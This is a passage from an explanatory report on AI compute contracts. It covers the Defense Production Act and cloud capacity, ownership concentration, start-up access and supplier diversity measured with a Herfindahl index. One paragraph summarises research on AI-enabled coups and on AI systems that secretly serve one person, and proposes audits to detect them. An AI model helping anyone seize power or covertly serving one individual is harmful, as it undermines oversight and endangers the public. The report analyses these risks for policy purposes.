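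The act probably covers cloud capacity, since it applies to services and facilities and defines both broadly. Its rules are easy to apply to a new data hall, because the company can deliver it to the military first and to the lab later. They are harder to apply if the company would have to take chips from a lab in the middle of a training run. The act gives defense work priority over "performance" of other contracts, which could include a service already running, but its rules suit factories with delivery schedules better than clusters in constant use.

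A lab that lost capacity this way would have little chance of recovering its losses from the supplier, because the act protects companies from damages for acts that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court threw out an award of about $25 million that the airline had won over jets delivered late during the Vietnam War. The court held that the act could excuse delays caused by military priorities, even where officials had asked for priority informally. A cloud company that served the military first at the Pentagon's request might therefore have the same defense. The lab would at least owe nothing for the missing capacity, even under a take-or-pay clause.

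The government could justify ordering compute more easily than what the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic. Amazon already rents out chips, so the government would only be getting priority over other customers. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell Claude without its two restrictions, and the rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, since the restrictions were only contract terms and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems.

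The Pentagon did not carry out the threat. It places about 300,000 rated orders a year, but no publicly known order has taken cloud capacity from a frontier lab. The government does not routinely publish rated orders, so a small one for cloud capacity could have gone unnoticed. An order that took hundreds of megawatts from Anthropic would be harder to hide, because the company would probably have to tell its shareholders. In 2023, the Biden administration issued an executive order that used a different part of the act to demand information about powerful models and large computing clusters. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

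## Do these contracts concentrate control over AI or spread it?

Governments rarely override compute contracts, so companies normally decide who gets the chips. Observers disagree about which companies have the most control. Competition regulators mostly worry about the few cloud companies that own the chips. Small AI companies that cannot rent enough compute have more reason to worry about the labs that reserve it years ahead. The labs and their suppliers answer that nobody dominates, because each big lab now buys from several suppliers and most big suppliers serve several labs.

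### Owners as gatekeepers

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

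A company that owns chips can refuse to rent them out. *硅谷AI现状*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for compute and Meta turned him down. A few people can also control who gets chips within a company. At Google, co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes moves chips to projects he considers important, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, reportedly left for OpenAI after his team lost compute to other work.

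In June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it was inclined to designate their cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms. Its announcement, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), calls AWS and Azure an "important gateway" between businesses and their customers, although neither meets the law's usual size thresholds. According to The Next Web's *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*, designation would limit how far the two companies could lock in customers or favor their own products, and violations could bring fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

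The Commission looked at cloud services in general, so its view is only indirect evidence about AI labs. It is also unclear whether a rule against self-preferencing would cover the case that matters most to a lab, where a cloud company fills its own data hall before its customer's.

Some researchers wanted cloud companies to act as gatekeepers. In March 2024, before most of the current contracts existed, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that compute providers protect models from theft, keep records, check who their customers are and help enforce government rules. A provider could do part of this without reading a customer's data. To estimate the size of a training run, it would multiply

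chips × operations per second × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds.

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six weeks at 40 percent of full speed. That is roughly a seventh of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model.

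CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI allows usage statistics of this kind, but CoreWeave gives up most of the other powers a gatekeeper would need. It may not look at what OpenAI runs or suspend the service over misuse. An owner that has signed such terms can refuse the next contract but has little control over how its compute is used under the current one.

### Chips that labs command but do not own

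If owners give up these powers, the labs that rent the chips gain them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts every kind of chip into Nvidia H100s:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
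| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta's frontier lab | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in two years, almost entirely on rented machines.

Labs can't freely use all of this capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, when a cloud company itself sells access to a lab's models, as Amazon does with Claude, the lab may be unable to move the chips running them to research. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could change by 10 to 25 percent depending on how it counts such arrangements.

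The most serious reason to worry about concentrated use comes from *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which argues that a few senior people in an AI company or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, persuasion and cyberattacks, and use them to seize power. The paper is concerned with access to models, but compute contracts also matter because a supplier with terms like CoreWeave's could neither see such misuse nor decide on its own to stop it.

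Giving the compute owner more power would not necessarily reduce the risk of misuse. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX develop their own models, and their executives could misuse AI too. A right to inspect a rival's work would give them even more information and influence.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits to detect AI systems that secretly serve one person, and sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Compute contracts complicate this last recommendation, because a government that buys both Claude and ChatGPT has two AI suppliers that both depend partly on Amazon's and Microsoft's data centers.

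### What is left for everyone else

As the big labs reserved more capacity, start-ups found compute harder to rent. Wallstreetcn reports that some cloud companies now ask start-ups for multi-year contracts, up to 30 percent of the price in advance, or a guarantor. The hourly price of renting an H100 for a year rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

Suppose a start-up needs 1,000 H100s for three months. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, that costs about $5 million. If the cloud company insists on a three-year contract at the same price, the total is about $62 million. A 30 percent advance would then be $18.5 million, more than three times the cost of the compute the start-up needs.

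Start-ups have found some ways around the shortage of compute. The start-up investor Y Combinator set up a GPU cluster for its companies in July 2026, and a firm called San Francisco Compute looks for underused servers. Companies that rent compute and resell it have also struggled to find enough, and some have begun buying their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*.

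The evidence about universities and governments is thinner. Universities usually pay for computing from grants that last a few years, so most would struggle to sign a five-year commitment. Governments have more options because they can build their own clusters, and the US government can also place priority orders for defense.

High prices alone do not prove that the labs' contracts caused the shortage. Long contracts also help suppliers borrow money and build, so some of the capacity would not exist without them. If a lab reserves R megawatts and its contract leads the supplier to build b × R megawatts that it would not otherwise have built, everyone else loses

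(1 − b) × R.

If a lab reserves 400 megawatts and the contract adds only 300 megawatts to the total supply, the other 100 come from other users. When money is the main obstacle to building, a contract adds nearly all the capacity it reserves. It adds less when chips are the obstacle, because a supplier with a signed contract may only be outbidding others for the same chips. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) describes growing shortages of memory and of packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Reservations are therefore likely to take the most capacity from others in their first year or two, before factories can expand.

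Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs. However, it warns that their share could become much larger within a few years.

By late November 2026 the shortage was easing, at least for Nvidia chips. In *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) relays reports that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15 or more per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, about what Anthropic and Google already paid. Before the cut, then, small customers were paying roughly 25 to 55 percent more than the largest ones. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX is now offering to others at 23 percent below the market price.

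Some AI developers may have reserved more compute than they need. Brokers have the impression that several are trying to pass on unneeded servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. Subletting returns unused capacity to the market, but some contracts, such as OpenAI's with CoreWeave, restrict it. This makes crowding out worse, because chips can sit idle while others look for compute.

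### Do several suppliers check each other?

The labs present their many contracts as a source of reliability. In an announcement republished by its investor GIC, Anthropic listed new agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX. It said Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

There is good evidence that competition among companies that own compute helps a lab get it. When Meta turned Anthropic down, SpaceX rented Anthropic an entire data center, although SpaceX sells a rival to Claude. OpenAI once needed Microsoft's permission to build capacity even for its own use, and now buys compute from at least five companies.

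However, competition between suppliers mainly protects a lab from high prices and refusals. It does little to restrain what the lab does with the chips, and may make the lab harder to restrain. If one of Anthropic's four suppliers cut it off over a dangerous experiment, Anthropic could move the experiment to another, provided it had enough suitable chips there. Each supplier also sees only its own part of the lab's work.

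The Herfindahl index is a common way to measure how spread out Anthropic's supply is. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If n suppliers have equal shares, H is 1/n, so 1/H is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same H. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have about 44, 40 and 16 percent of Anthropic's minimum commitments. Squaring and adding these shares gives an H of 0.193 + 0.159 + 0.026, or about 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equal suppliers. OpenAI's H was 1 while it could buy only from Microsoft.

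The result depends heavily on what the calculation includes:

| What is counted | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three minimums | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| The minimums plus SpaceX's $120.5 billion ceiling | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| The minimums plus $137.5 billion of extra TPU capacity, all credited to Google | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Yearly payments: average minimums plus SpaceX's full fee | 0.36 | 2.8 |
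| OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras | 0.32 | 3.1 |

The $137.5 billion is the midpoint of Anthropic's estimate. Google provides only part of that capacity, so the true index would be lower, but all of the capacity relies on chips that Google designs.

SpaceX receives just over half of what Anthropic pays its compute suppliers each year. The index does not adjust for how long each supplier is committed, although SpaceX will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice and Amazon is bound until 2036.

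The index also assumes that a lab can replace one supplier's chips with another's. In the same announcement, Anthropic called AWS its primary cloud provider and training partner. If Anthropic has adapted its largest training runs to Amazon's Trainium chips, it depends mostly on Amazon for those runs, however much it spends with other suppliers.

The suppliers are also exposed to many of the same problems. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. If each of three suppliers has a 10 percent chance of delivering late in a given year, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are late is 0.1 percent. If half of each supplier's risk instead comes from a chip shortage that would delay them all, that chance rises to about 5 percent, but the index stays the same.

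An index for one lab does not measure how much its suppliers overlap with another lab's. Amazon and Microsoft account for 56 percent of Anthropic's minimums and about 53 percent of OpenAI's announced contracts. A long outage at either company would hurt both labs, even though each lab appears to have spread its risk.

### Warning signs

Outsiders can watch new contracts for changes that may suggest control is becoming more concentrated, though each change below could also have an ordinary business reason.

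| Change | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | What would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exclusivity | One side wants to cut a rival off from chips or customers | A supplier needs a committed customer before it builds unusual machines | Whether the clause names competitors, and whether they can get similar capacity elsewhere |
| Shorter notice to end a contract | The supplier wants a threat it can use in a dispute | The lab expects cheaper chips soon, or the owner may need its own back | Whether both sides have the right, and how long the lab would need to find a replacement |
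| A right to cut off service over how the lab uses it | A competitor could use a safety complaint to gain leverage | The supplier wants to stop fraud, attacks or dangerous uses | Who decides that the lab broke the rule, and whether the lab can appeal first |
| One buyer taking whole sites | The lab is locking up scarce capacity | Large training runs need thousands of chips on one network, and lenders like a single reliable tenant | Whether the site is new or used to serve other customers |
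| A contract disappearing from public filings | The companies want to hide a change in the terms | The supplier has grown, so the contract is no longer important enough to report | Whether the customer's share of the supplier's revenue has really fallen |

The SpaceX deal raised three of these concerns in May 2026 because it covered a whole site, included a 90-day exit, and came with Musk's claim of a right to take back compute from a harmful AI. So far, events have mostly supported the innocent explanations. SpaceX has added capacity instead of withdrawing it, and Anthropic has used the flexibility to give up older chips.

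Two changes together would be more suspicious than one. For example, a supplier might gain the right to leave at short notice just after the lab had promised not to buy compute elsewhere. The supplier could then demand more money or a say in the lab's research, and the lab would find it hard to refuse.

### What outsiders cannot see

Most of these changes would be hard to spot because companies keep the relevant clauses private. SpaceX argued that its business was not "substantially dependent" on its contracts with Anthropic, which would exempt it from filing them. Companies that do file a contract can black out parts of it, as CoreWeave did. Since 2019 they have not needed the US securities regulator's approval first, though the regulator can later ask for the full text.

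The disclosure test depends on the filing company's size, so the largest suppliers reveal the least. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found in July 2026 that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in the suppliers' filings only within much larger totals. SpaceX had listed its smaller contract with Anthropic separately, including the monthly fee and notice period. Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed the minimums for the Google and Amazon deals, but outsiders still cannot read the contracts.

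Estimates of who has the chips are too rough to fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia chips each cloud company owns by combining Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the companies' spending. Estimating who uses the chips is harder. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and does not publish the split. Epoch's estimate for DeepMind spans a range of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the median estimate of all the compute Anthropic was using. A lab could therefore rent a site the size of Colossus 1 without visibly changing such an estimate.

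Several proposals would give governments more information. The plan by Heim and colleagues would have cloud companies keep records of their largest customers and how much compute each one uses. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that develop very large models or own very large clusters. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In Europe, companies designated under the Digital Markets Act must report to the European Commission on how they comply, and must publish a summary of that report.

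These proposals mostly concern how much compute a company has or how it treats its customers. None would require labs and suppliers to publish their terms on exclusivity, priority or suspension. The companies have some good reasons to object to full publication. Suppliers could use published prices to avoid competing with one another, and details of a site's security could help attackers.

A regulator could instead collect the main clauses confidentially and publish how many contracts contain each one. The FTC's study of AI partnerships did something similar, but it was a one-time study and rarely gave exact counts. A yearly count would show whether exclusivity, or rights to cut off service based on how it is used, were becoming more common, without revealing which companies had agreed to them.
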